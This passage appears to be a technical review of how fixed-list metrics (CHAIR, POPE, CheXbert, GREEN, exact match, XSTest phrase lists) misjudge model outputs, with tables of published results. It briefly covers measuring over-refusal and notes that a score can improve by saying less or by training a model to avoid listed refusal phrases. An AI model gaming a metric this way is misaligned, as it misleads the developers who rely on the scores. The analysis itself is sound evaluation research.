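Longer captions contain more words that the script can misread, but length explains only part of the difference between models, and style explains the rest. Qwen3-VL-8B's captions are 3.5 times as long as LLaVA-1.5-7B's and caused 14 times as many of these false alarms. The Qwen models cause three to four times as many false alarms per word because they often call things orange and describe people as seated.

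CHAIR's count is the sum of two numbers:

objects flagged = real hallucinations + false alarms

As models improve, the number of real errors tends to fall. The number of false alarms depends on how much a model writes and which words it chooses, so it can stay the same or grow. False alarms then make up a growing share of the score.

Wang and Lai's own method for reducing hallucinations, CLOSE, checks each object as the model writes and makes the model rewrite the text if the object is probably not there. At its strictest setting for Qwen3-VL-8B, CHAIR's count of hallucinations fell from 440 to 137, or 69%, and CHAIR still flagged a hallucinated object in 24.4% of the captions. The rules identified 123 of those 137 as false alarms. Excluding false alarms caught by the rules, the count fell from 313 to 14, or 96%, and the judge called none of the 14 absent in both passes.

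Simple probability predicts a floor of about that height. If captions contain an average of *a* false alarms each, scattered at random, then:

share of captions with at least one false alarm = 1 − e^(−a)

Here *a* is 123/500, or about 0.25, so a model that never hallucinated but wrote in the same style would get a CHAIRs score of about 22%.

Subtracting the error counts of two versions of one model mostly cancels the false alarms. CLOSE removed 303 flagged objects by the official count and 299 by the corrected one. The false alarms don't cancel in a percentage, which is how most papers report improvements. CLOSE's reduction is 69% by the official count and 96% by the corrected one. Wang and Lai have a reason to prefer the corrected count, since it makes their method look better, but they report both.

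False alarms don't cancel out when different models are compared either. They are partly why Qwen3-VL-8B's CHAIRs looks worse than LLaVA-1.5-7B's. After the rules remove the false alarms they can find, the order reverses, with 46.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 49.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The real gap is uncertain, because Wang and Lai checked the remaining objects against the images only for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### When the reference labels are wrong

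Even a metric that interpreted every sentence correctly would depend on the labels. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* reports that an inspection of thousands of COCO's outlines found imprecise borders, skipped objects and wrong labels. Imprecise borders don't affect CHAIR. Neither does a skipped object if the annotators outlined another of the same category in the image, because the script only checks whether the category is present. Wrong labels and categories that annotators missed altogether do matter.

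Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, measured how common these errors are in POPE, the set of yes-or-no questions that many papers report alongside CHAIR. For each of 500 COCO images, POPE asks about three objects that are present and three that are absent, with answers taken from COCO's outlines. Its three versions differ in whether the absent objects are chosen at random, by how common they are overall ("popular"), or by how often they appear with the objects in the image ("adversarial"). Two people re-examined all 500 images and agreed on an answer of yes, no or ambiguous for each question.

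| Original answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random version | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular version | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial version | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" answers came from lookalikes. COCO's annotators had labeled parsley as broccoli, a scooter as a motorcycle, and a folded kite on someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" answers came from objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle counts as a car.

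Wrong labels and missing labels have opposite effects on CHAIR. If parsley is labeled as broccoli, CHAIR accepts a caption that mentions broccoli and misses the error. If the person behind the glass is unlabeled, CHAIR flags a correct mention of that person as an error. The percentages don't apply directly to CHAIR, because it also uses human-written captions and checks only the objects that a model mentions.

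The 0.3% rate applies to every category not labeled in an image, which is most of the 80. If an image has labels for five categories, the other 75 count as absent, and 0.3% of 75 is about 0.2, which would mean one overlooked object in every four or five images. This estimate is rough because it is based on only four or five wrong answers among 1,500, but a model that gives very detailed descriptions is likely to mention some of the overlooked objects.

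Correcting the labels changed which models ranked highest. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong reference answers and dropped the ambiguous questions. They ranked 17 models by F1, averaged over the three versions. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
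| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The models that fell had answered "yes" more often than the ones that rose. When the original labels wrongly listed an object as present, models gained credit for saying "yes" and lost it for correctly saying "no". On the random version, false positives nearly doubled for most models under the corrected labels, rising from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B.

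Only 1.4 points separated first and twelfth place in the original scores, so small corrections could move a model several places. Rankings based on precision or coverage alone were more stable. Another pair of annotators might also have judged different cases to be "ambiguous".

Label errors matter more for a system that makes few mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a method that answers some questions after a single view of the image and examines others more closely. By POPE's original labels, 234 of its single-view answers were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these are right, 41 are dropped as ambiguous, and 56, about a quarter, are still wrong. The share of real mistakes may be higher across all the system's answers, because the single-view set probably leaves out many hard questions, on which the system would make more of them.

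ImageNet, a dataset for testing whether a model can name what a picture shows, has the same problem as COCO. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports new labels for 625 ImageNet categories, which raised the scores of models that handle both images and text by up to 10.8%. Much of these models' apparent weakness compared with specialized image classifiers came from wrong labels and the test setup.

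### Do the errors change research conclusions?

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues used CHAIR's verdicts to test seven methods for detecting hallucinations from the captioning model's internal signals or output probabilities. They found that a word's position in the caption predicted hallucination about as well as many of these methods did, because later words are more often wrong. They also found that several of the methods relied on position themselves.

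They knew that CHAIR misreads words and left "orange" out of their main analysis. Putting it back did not change their conclusions. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caption with the objects CHAIR had found in it, and asked which words referred to objects in the image. This removed 10% to 15% of the objects for three of the six models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. The relative performance of the detection methods stayed much the same, and the methods that had relied on position still did.

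The findings therefore seem robust to misread words. This is plausible because Chen and colleagues compare methods on the same captions, so a false alarm about an orange cat affects every method. The hallucination rates themselves may still be inaccurate.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not catch missing labels, because it never saw the images and could not check whether a supposedly hallucinated object was there. If captions tend to mention small background objects last, and annotators tend to overlook those objects, missing labels would make late words look hallucinated more often than they are and exaggerate the link the study reports between position and hallucination.

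Chen and colleagues repeated their tests on Objects365, a dataset with different labels and a longer list of objects, and found similar patterns. However, the share of objects counted as hallucinated rose from 15% to 41% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 21% to 44% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models may make more mistakes on those images and objects, or the labels may be less complete. Someone would have to look at the images to distinguish these explanations.

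## Fixed labels in radiology reports, question answering and refusal detection

Evaluators also check text against lists of diseases, accepted answers or stock phrases. Like CHAIR's list, these cause both missed errors and false alarms, and which is more common varies by task.

### Fourteen labels for a chest X-ray

After a chest X-ray, a radiologist writes a short report of what the image shows. Vision-language models can draft such reports, and developers grade a draft by comparing it with the radiologist's version, the reference report. A common tool for this is CheXbert, a small language model that reduces any report to 14 labels. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, trained it on the output of an older rule-based program and then on about 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand. Grading takes four steps:

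1. CheXbert reads the reference report and looks for 12 kinds of abnormality, such as pneumonia, fractures and edema (fluid in the lungs). It also looks for medical devices and for a statement that nothing is wrong.
2. It marks each abnormality as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned.
3. It does the same for the draft.
4. A script compares the two sets of labels and computes F1.

CheXbert interprets sentences much better than CHAIR's word search does. For example, it distinguishes "no pneumothorax" from "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). On 687 test reports, its labels reached an F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.805 for a radiologist graded against a colleague's labels. It scores lower on some findings, such as lung lesions (0.66), but the main problem is that its labels don't cover everything in a report.

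In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with clinicians to collect changes to a report that could affect a patient's care. The invented draft below combines four of these changes.

| Reference report | Draft | Label for both |
|---|---|---|
| Old rib fractures on the left | Old rib fractures on the right | Fracture: present |
| 3 cm mass in the left lung | 8 cm mass in the left lung | Lung lesion: present |
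| Edema has improved | Edema has worsened | Edema: present |
| Heart mildly enlarged | Heart severely enlarged | Enlarged heart: present |
| No pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax: absent |

If CheXbert labels every line correctly, the two sets are identical and the draft gets a perfect score, although four of its five statements are wrong. A more accurate labeler would give the same result, because the labels don't record side, size, severity or change over time.

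CheXbert also does not record findings outside its 14 labels, such as a hysterectomy. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that Merlin, a model that drafts reports on abdominal CT scans, stated that the patient had had a hysterectomy in 86% of the test scans whose reference report describes a prostate.

Many studies still report CheXbert scores. According to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, these scores are hard to compare because some studies use all 14 labels, others use only five, and they average the results in different ways. CheXbert is appealing partly because it is fast, labeling 190,460 reports in about 18 minutes on a single graphics card. Researchers now often add other metrics. For instance, *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026)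 also uses RadGraph F1, GREEN and SRR-BERT, a labeler with 55 labels.

### Metrics that read more of the report

RadGraph F1 compares the findings in two reports without using a list of diseases. A trained model marks the body parts and observations in each report and the relations between them, and the score measures how much the two sets overlap. Changing "left" to "right" reduces the overlap, so RadGraph F1 can detect an error that CheXbert cannot. But a harmless change of wording also reduces it. Li and colleagues give the example of one report that says "retrocardiac opacity" and another that describes an opacity behind the heart.

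The model that marks up the reports also makes mistakes, with an F1 of about 0.73 to 0.82 on reports it was not trained on. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* concludes that even a perfectly faithful draft would score well below 1. This is plausible for a correct draft in different words, but it can't be true of a word-for-word copy, because the model would make the same mistakes in both texts. Published systems typically score between 0.15 and 0.49, and it is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from errors in the drafts.

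RadCliQ combines RadGraph F1, a CheXbert similarity score and two general measures of text similarity. Its developers weighted these measures to predict how many errors radiologists count in a draft.

GREEN asks a language model to compare the reports directly. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to count the findings that match and the errors that could change a clinical decision:

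GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

If no finding matches, the score is zero. In the example above, only the statement about pneumothorax matches, so a model that catches all four errors gives a score of 1/5, or 20%.

However, GREEN also has a fixed list of six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make, and a missing comparison. Li and colleagues point out that these types don't properly cover size, distance, uncertainty or contradictions within a report, so the 8 cm mass doesn't clearly fit any of them. If the model counts the mass as a match and detects the other three errors, the score doubles to 2/5, or 40%.

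GREEN's prompt, reproduced in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), asks the model for missing and false findings but also tells it to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. A model that took the second instruction literally would ignore two of the six error types.

### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers test these metrics against errors that radiologists counted by hand. The best-known collection is ReXVal, which Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. Six radiologists compared each of 50 reference reports with four candidates, counted errors of the six types that GREEN later adopted, and recorded whether each error was clinically significant. The candidates were reports on other patients, chosen because they scored as close to the reference on existing metrics, so they are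 better than many drafts a model would write.

In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a successor with 208 reference reports and three model-written drafts of each. Corbière and colleagues then compared the metrics on both collections and on two newer ones, RadPref and MetricEval-BodyCT. For RadPref, three radiologists judged two drafts for each of 100 chest X-ray reports. MetricEval-BodyCT contains 300 drafts of chest and abdominal CT reports, and a language model inserted up to seven errors in each draft.

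The table gives Kendall's tau, which measures how well the metric and the radiologists agree on which of two drafts is worse. Tau is the share of all pairs of drafts on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, adjusted for ties. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.63 means that they order about 82% of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.18 means 59%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

| Metric | ReXVal, all errors | RadEval, significant errors | RadPref, significant errors | Body CT, significant errors |
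|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| SRR-BERT (55 labels) | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | not given | 0.77 | 0.40 |

The older metrics do far worse on RadEval's drafts than on ReXVal. The two columns count different errors, which explains some of the drop, and ReXVal also flatters RadCliQ, because Yu and colleagues used the same annotations to build it. CheXbert isn't in this comparison, but Xu and colleagues tested it on their own drafts and found a tau of −0.07, so drafts with higher scores had slightly more significant errors. (The 95% interval runs from −0.14 to −0.01, so the effect is small at most.)

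CheXbert did much better on omitted findings. Among drafts of the same report, its scores tracked the number of omissions with a tau of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for GREEN. This makes sense because an omission changes a label from "present" to "not mentioned". None of the nine metrics in the study showed a statistically significant link with the radiologists' counts of wrong locations, wrong severities or either kind of comparison error.

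The two newest metrics in the table also use language models. *CRIMSON* (2026) weights errors by their clinical consequences. RadMatch splits each report into single findings, pairs them up, grades ten attributes of each pair, including side, severity, measurements and change over time, and counts the significant errors. In principle it can catch all four errors in the invented draft, but its rules treat a switched side as minor if neither finding matters much. A switched side for old rib fractures might therefore count as minor, whereas Li and colleagues class it as clinically significant.

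RadMatch's lead is probably smaller than it appears in the table. RadMatch counts errors, as the radiologists did, while GREEN's main score is a ratio. When Ostmeier and colleagues used GREEN's raw error count instead, its tau on ReXVal rose from 0.63 to 0.79, the same as RadMatch's. On RadEval, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10 when the comparison includes only drafts of the same report. Corbière and colleagues also found that when they asked the same language model for the number of significant errors in a single request, its counts agreed with radiologists' about as well as those from their whole procedure. The main advantage of the longer procedure is that a radiologist can check which findings led to each counted error.

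The figures for radiologists aren't a firm upper limit either. Ostmeier and colleagues report 0.81 for ReXVal but also report agreement between the radiologists of only about 0.4 to 0.64, so the higher figure may come from comparing each radiologist with the group's average. On the CT reports, two radiologists agreed fairly well on how many errors a draft contained (0.69) but less well on how many were significant (0.40).

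### Serious errors that radiology metrics still miss

The metrics' clearest gaps are still wrong severities and unreported changes since the last scan. Corbière and colleagues found that no metric, including RadMatch, was significantly related to the number of either error in RadEval's drafts. Wrong measurements also seem hard to detect. On the CT reports, two radiologists' counts of measurement errors agreed at 0.82, but no metric's score agreed with those counts above 0.17. That test is harsh, because it compares a score for the whole report with one rare type of error, and only 18 of the 100 cases were informative. A metric that counted measurement errors separately might do better.

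Some metrics also don't penalize a report for omitting an important negative finding. If a doctor orders a scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs, "no pulmonary embolism" may be the most important line in the report. CRIMSON compares only abnormal findings, so a draft can leave that line out without penalty. RadMatch also extracts normal findings and classifies this omission as critical.

Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 cases and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. Of the 88 errors they considered significant, RadMatch had rated 10 as insignificant and missed 3. But the radiologists saw RadMatch's decisions before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

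A single score can also hide a serious error among trivial ones. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) notes that a dangerous error and a harmless one may lower a draft's score by the same amount.

None of these metrics uses the scan itself. If the radiologist overlooked a fracture and the model found it, RadMatch counts the fracture as an unsupported finding, just as CHAIR penalizes a caption for mentioning an object that COCO's annotators missed.

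### Exact match in question answering

To test a model's general knowledge, evaluators often ask short factual questions and compare the response with a list of accepted answers. Exact match, the strict version, requires the response to equal a listed answer, usually after a script converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation. A looser version accepts any response that contains a listed answer. If the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the list contains only "Mary Shelley", the looser version accepts "The author was Mary Shelley" but exact match rejects it.

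| Response | Exact match | Looser match | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | accepted | accepted | yes |
| The author was Mary Shelley. | rejected | accepted | yes |
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | rejected | rejected | yes |
| Not Mary Shelley but her husband, Percy. | rejected | accepted | no |

Older question-answering systems copied a few words from a document, so their answers were likely to match a listed one. Language models write their own sentences, so word matching more often rejects correct answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked answers to a popular set of questions by hand in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. In more than half of the cases where word matching failed, the answer meant the same as a listed one. Matching with patterns that allow for different spellings ranked the systems as people did but was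 still too strict. At the time, the researchers saw no substitute for human grading.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) shows how much the grading method could matter by comparing word matching with human grading for five systems, including ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat, on two sets of questions. The letters below stand for the systems in the order of the published results.

| System | Natural Questions, word matching | Natural Questions, people | TriviaQA, word matching | TriviaQA, people |
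|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.2% (3rd) | 69.7% (4th) | 73.5% (4th) | 74.0% (4th) |
| B | 50.7% (5th) | 70.3% (3rd) | 71.0% (5th) | 72.6% (5th) |
| C | 57.9% (4th) | 63.0% (5th) | 76.7% (3rd) | 76.7% (3rd) |
| D | 61.8% (2nd) | 80.3% (1st) | 82.1% (1st) | 86.8% (1st) |
| E | 65.4% (1st) | 78.2% (2nd) | 81.6% (2nd) | 85.2% (2nd) |

On Natural Questions, human grading raised every score by 5 to 20 percentage points and changed every system's rank. On TriviaQA, the scores rose by less than 5 points and the ranks stayed the same, probably because its answer lists include many alternative names for each answer.

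These gains understate the number of false alarms, because some wrong answers also slip through:

human accuracy − measured accuracy = correct answers rejected − wrong answers accepted

with both terms on the right as shares of all answers. System B's gain of 19.6 points means that word matching rejected correct answers to at least 19.6% of the questions. System C's identical scores on TriviaQA could reflect perfect grading or two kinds of mistake that happened to cancel out.

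### Multiple choice and answer matching

Multiple-choice tests avoid the matching problem by making the model pick from a list, but they give credit for guesses. If a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest among four options, it scores 60% + 40%/4 = 70% on average. If it can rule out two of the four options on each guess, it scores 80%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models could often answer questions from popular tests by seeing only the options.

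The alternative it proposes, answer matching, has three steps:

1. The model gets the question without the options and answers in its own words.
2. A second language model receives this response and a reference answer.
3. It decides whether the two match.

In the *Frankenstein* example, the second model should accept "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" and reject the answer that names her husband. In the study, multiple choice and grading by a language model without a reference answer both agreed poorly with human grading. Answer matching significantly changed the rankings of several models. Within two years, the recommended way to grade short answers had changed from human grading to a language model with a reference answer.

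Answer matching still depends on the reference. If the question is "Name a moon of Jupiter" and the only reference is Europa, a strict matcher will reject Ganymede. Answer matching therefore works best when a question has a single answer or the reference covers every acceptable one.

### Phrase lists for refusals

Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests because the wording sounds dangerous. *XSTest* (2023) measures this with 250 safe prompts, which a model should answer, and 200 unsafe ones, which it should refuse. The simplest automatic scoring method counts every reply that contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

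People who label replies for XSTest instead mark each one as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which mixes the two. A reply that only suggests an alternative counts as a full refusal, such as one in the paper that suggests decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. The invented replies below respond to a question about the best way to smash a piñata, and the phrase list contains "I'm sorry" and "I can't help".

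| Reply | Phrase list | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | refusal | full refusal |
| Instead of smashing it, you could decorate it. | no refusal | full refusal |
| I'd rather not say how to hit it, but hang it from a strong branch. | no refusal | partial refusal |
| I'm sorry the last one wouldn't break! Try a heavier stick. | refusal | full compliance |

XSTest's developers labeled all the replies in their original study by hand, because refusals take many forms that differ between models. The task was fairly easy for people, and annotators agreed on 93.8% to 98.4% of each model's replies (kappa 0.89 to 0.97).

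Later researchers could score the test automatically with either a phrase list or GPT-4. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) tried the phrase list first, but switched to GPT-4 because the list missed some of the ways its models refused. GPT-4 still wrongly marked some replies as compliant because they gave a reason unrelated to safety. The paper doesn't report how many refusals the phrase list missed, but a simple calculation shows why even a moderate number matters.

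Suppose a model refuses 50 of the 250 safe prompts and 190 of the 200 unsafe ones, and the list matches 70% of the refusals in each group and no other responses. The measured refusal rate on safe prompts is 14% instead of 20%, so the model seems less overcautious than it is. On unsafe prompts the measured rate is 66.5% instead of 95%, so the model seems much more willing to help with harmful requests than it is.

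Matching against a fixed list of phrases also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each refuse 50 safe prompts, but one uses a listed phrase in 48 of its refusals and the other in only 20. Their measured refusal rates would be 19% and 8%, although they refuse equally often. A developer could produce the same apparent improvement by training a model to stop apologizing.

### How each metric treats unlisted text

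The three tasks differ in what a metric does with text that matches nothing on its list.

| Metric | Treatment of unlisted text | Main mistake | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | ignores it | missed errors | a drafting model that gets sides, sizes or severities wrong looks safe |
| Exact match | counts it as wrong | false alarms | models that answer in full sentences look less knowledgeable |
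| Phrase list | counts it as compliance | missed refusals | overcautious models look helpful, and safe models look unsafe |

Missed errors are most dangerous in radiology, because a doctor might act on them. They are also hardest to find there, because someone has to reread whole reports that received good scores. False alarms in question answering are easier to correct, because a reviewer only has to check the rejected answers. A missed refusal harms nobody directly, but it can lead a developer to adjust a model in the wrong direction.

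Changing the metric may exchange one kind of mistake for the other. RadGraph F1 can detect a finding reported on the wrong side, which CheXbert misses, but it penalizes correct findings described in unfamiliar words. Multiple-choice scoring avoids marking correct paraphrases wrong, but it gives credit for lucky guesses.

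## How a fixed-list score can improve while errors remain

A lower CHAIR score can mean that a model hallucinates less, but it can also mean that the model describes less of each image or now invents objects that aren't on the list. On POPE, the yes-or-no test, a model can gain points by answering "yes" more often. Published methods have had each of these effects, usually without their developers intending it.

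### Saying less

A model can keep CHAIRi low by mentioning only a few obvious objects. Kaul and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model names one object correctly in a single caption and writes "A natural scene" for every other image. The whole test then contains one listed mention, and it is correct:

CHAIRi = 0 hallucinated mentions ÷ 1 mention = 0%

CHAIRs is 0% too, because no caption includes a hallucinated object.

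Limiting caption length has the same effect, but milder. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) had a LLaVA model describe 500 COCO images under two length limits. The last column is calculated from CHAIRi and coverage.

| Limit | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 46.2% | 12.9% | 80.3% | 84% |
| 64 tokens | 21.0% | 6.2% | 66.3% | 78% |

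With the same model and images, the shorter limit more than halved both hallucination scores but also lowered coverage by 14 points. Shorter captions tend to lower CHAIRs in any case. CHAIRi probably fell because the limit cuts off the end of a caption, where errors are more common.

Training can push a model in the same direction, even without a fixed list. Ben-Kish and colleagues developed MOCHa, which uses reinforcement learning: the captioning model writes captions, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward the kind that earned more. The reward has three parts:

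reward = α × fidelity + (1 − α) × adequacy − penalty for drifting from the original model

Fidelity is scored as 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is a language model's estimate of the probability that the new caption contradicts one written by a person. "A natural scene" contradicts almost nothing, so it would score close to the maximum of 1. Vague captions do badly on adequacy, which measures how similar in meaning the two captions are.

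When Ben-Kish and colleagues rewarded fidelity alone (α = 1), the captions became less detailed and worse overall. When they rewarded adequacy alone (α = 0), hallucinations did not improve. Values in between improved on the original model in both respects. With α at 0.5, the share of BLIP-Large's captions that contained a hallucinated object fell from 3.5% to 3.1%, while CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, rose slightly from 138.4 to 139.6. This small improvement shows that a model can hallucinate less without becoming vaguer.

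### What coverage, F1 and length reveal

The trade-off between hallucination and coverage is clearest in CLOSE, the method that checks each object as a model generates text. Wang and Lai can set the share of object mentions that CLOSE rejects, starting with those it rates riskiest. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images at several settings.

| Share refused | Captions with a hallucination | Hallucinated objects | Real objects | Coverage | F1 |
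|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.0% | 431 | 1,232 | 80.1% | 82.9% |
| 20% | 29.2% | 183 | 1,198 | 77.8% | 84.8% |
| 30% | 16.2% | 92 | 1,103 | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| 40% | 6.6% | 35 | 970 | 63.0% | 76.8% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 19 | 826 | 53.7% | 69.6% |

Refusing 20% of mentions was worthwhile, since it removed 248 hallucinated objects for a net loss of 34 real ones. Raising the refusal rate from 40% to 50% removed only 16 more hallucinated objects and lost another 144 real ones, or nine for each hallucinated object removed. CHAIRs improves at every step, so the 50% setting would look best in a paper that reported only CHAIRs.

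F1 gives a more useful picture here, because it rises at first and then falls well below its starting point. But F1 gives precision and coverage equal weight, and not everyone wants that. Kaul and colleagues prefer F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, because their benchmark is meant to measure hallucination:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × coverage ÷ (0.25 × precision + coverage)

This formula gives 84.8% for both the original model and the 50% setting in the table above, although the 50% setting mentions a third fewer real objects. Their F1 scores differ by 13 points. Any combined score includes a judgment about how many omissions are as bad as one invention. That number might be different for a museum guide than for a tool that describes street crossings to blind pedestrians. Reporting precision and coverage separately lets readers make that judgment themselves.

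Shi, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*, also point out that very short captions score well on CHAIR. They propose a combined score called HAR, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the average of CHAIRs and CHAIRi. Their method cut CHAIRs for the model LLaVA-NEXT-7B from 22.4% to 6.6%, but HAR rose only from 0.736 to 0.738. The captions became 29% shorter and coverage fell from 64.4% to 60.2%, although they write that the gains did not sacrifice caption length or informativeness. Many users would accept shorter, less complete captions in return for so few hallucinations.

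Caption length is a weaker check than coverage. At CLOSE's 50% setting, LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions had 19% fewer tokens but mentioned 33% fewer real objects. At its strictest setting, Qwen3-VL-8B's captions were only 3% shorter but mentioned 15% fewer real objects. Captions can even get longer while covering less. In one variant of their method, Shi and colleagues pushed the model away from likely hallucinations without pulling it toward the image. Captions became 10% longer and CHAIRs fell from 53.0% to 46.4%, but coverage dropped from 81.0% to 76.6%. Many of the captions were repetitive or described a single object.

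F1 can miss repetition. *AdaIAT* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods, PAI and HGAI, that make a model give more weight to the image as it writes. This leaves less weight for the text it has already written, so the model tends to describe the same prominent object again. The paper measured repetition by dividing the number of different words in a caption by its total number of words.

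| Method (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | CHAIRs | F1 | Different words ÷ all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.0% | 77.9% | 0.60 |
| PAI | 31.8% | 77.7% | 0.50 |
| HGAI | 31.4% | 78.3% | 0.50 |
| AdaIAT | 31.4% | 79.4% | 0.60 |

PAI and HGAI reduced CHAIRs by more than a third and left F1 almost unchanged, but the captions became noticeably more repetitive. AdaIAT, the method Zhong and colleagues propose, gives more weight to the text already written and avoids this increase in repetition.

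When the script counts every mention, repeating a real object can also lower CHAIRi directly, because each repeat counts as another correct mention.

The most extreme case came from an early version of the method, which Zhong and colleagues applied to too many of the model's layers. CHAIRs fell to 1.1% and CHAIRi to 1.8%, the best scores in that comparison, but the model had stopped producing usable descriptions. F1 was only 30.3%, and distinct words made up less than 4% of the text. A word-variety score would have revealed this failure, but such scores also fall as texts get longer, so they are best for comparing captions of similar length.

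### When errors move off the list

Coverage and F1 usually depend on the same label list as the hallucination score, so they can show that a model mentions fewer listed objects but not what happens to the rest of the caption.

Sometimes a method fixes only the errors covered by a metric's list. Ben-Kish and colleagues compared MOCHa with TLC-A, an earlier method aimed at the objects on CHAIR's list. They scored both methods with CHAIR and with their own OpenCHAIR, which has no fixed list.

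| Model | CHAIRs | OpenCHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 3.5% | 19.2% |
| BLIP-Large with TLC-A | 2.8% | 19.2% |
| BLIP-Large with MOCHa | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| BLIP-2 with TLC-A | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| BLIP-2 with MOCHa | 2.3% | 16.6% |

TLC-A did better than MOCHa on CHAIR for both models but made no difference to OpenCHAIR. The differences are small, and OpenCHAIR uses computer-generated images, so the two scores come from different captions. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a method that works only on listed objects.

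An experiment by Wang and Lai shows that a method can also create new errors outside the list. When CLOSE rejects an object, it deletes the word and bans the listed spellings of that object, and the model continues from there. The model may then produce a related word that isn't listed. If "lamp" is on the list and "lantern" isn't, the model can replace an invented lamp with an invented lantern.

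To measure this, Wang and Lai had Qwen3-VL-8B describe 500 images from AMBER that they had not used to develop the method. They produced three sets of captions:

1. The original model wrote the first set without CLOSE.
2. For the second set, CLOSE checked only words on AMBER's official list and refused about 35% of the mentions it checked.
3. For the third set, CLOSE kept the same 35% target but also checked a much wider vocabulary of 21,451 nouns for physical things, taken from WordNet.

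Claude Opus 5.5 then looked at the images and judged every noun in all three sets in two separate passes, without knowing which set a noun came from. Wang and Lai counted a noun as hallucinated only if Claude judged the object absent in both passes, and as real only if it judged the object present in both. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Captions | Listed hallucinations | Unlisted hallucinations | All hallucinations | Real objects |
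|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 159 (5.4%) | 153 (4.9%) | 312 (5.1%) | 5,750 |
| Official list checked | 0 (0%) | 210 (6.7%) | 210 (4.1%) | 4,940 |
| Wider vocabulary checked | 2 (0.1%) | 7 (0.3%) | 9 (0.2%) | 4,346 |

Checking the official list removed every hallucination of a listed object that the judge had found. A metric using that list would show the hallucination rate falling from 5.4% to zero. The rate across all objects fell only from 5.1% to 4.1%, because the model invented 57 more unlisted objects (95% interval 29 to 85). By the earlier formula for the gap between the true and measured rates, the metric went from slightly overstating the error rate to missing all the remaining errors.

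The total number of hallucinations still fell by a third, so the method helped. But the captions also lost 810 real objects, about eight for every hallucination removed. Measured by the list alone, the loss would seem to be about five real objects per hallucination removed.

Checking the wider vocabulary left only nine hallucinations, a reduction of 97%. It also removed 1,404 real objects, or 24% of those in the original captions. That is a large loss, but it amounts to fewer than five real objects per hallucination removed, a better ratio than checking the official list gave.

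This third set also shows why coverage needs to include unlisted objects. When CLOSE checked the wider vocabulary instead of only the official list, some of its refusals were of unlisted words, so the captions kept more of the listed objects (2,311 instead of 2,002). Coverage based on AMBER's list would probably have risen, but the captions mentioned 12% fewer real objects overall.

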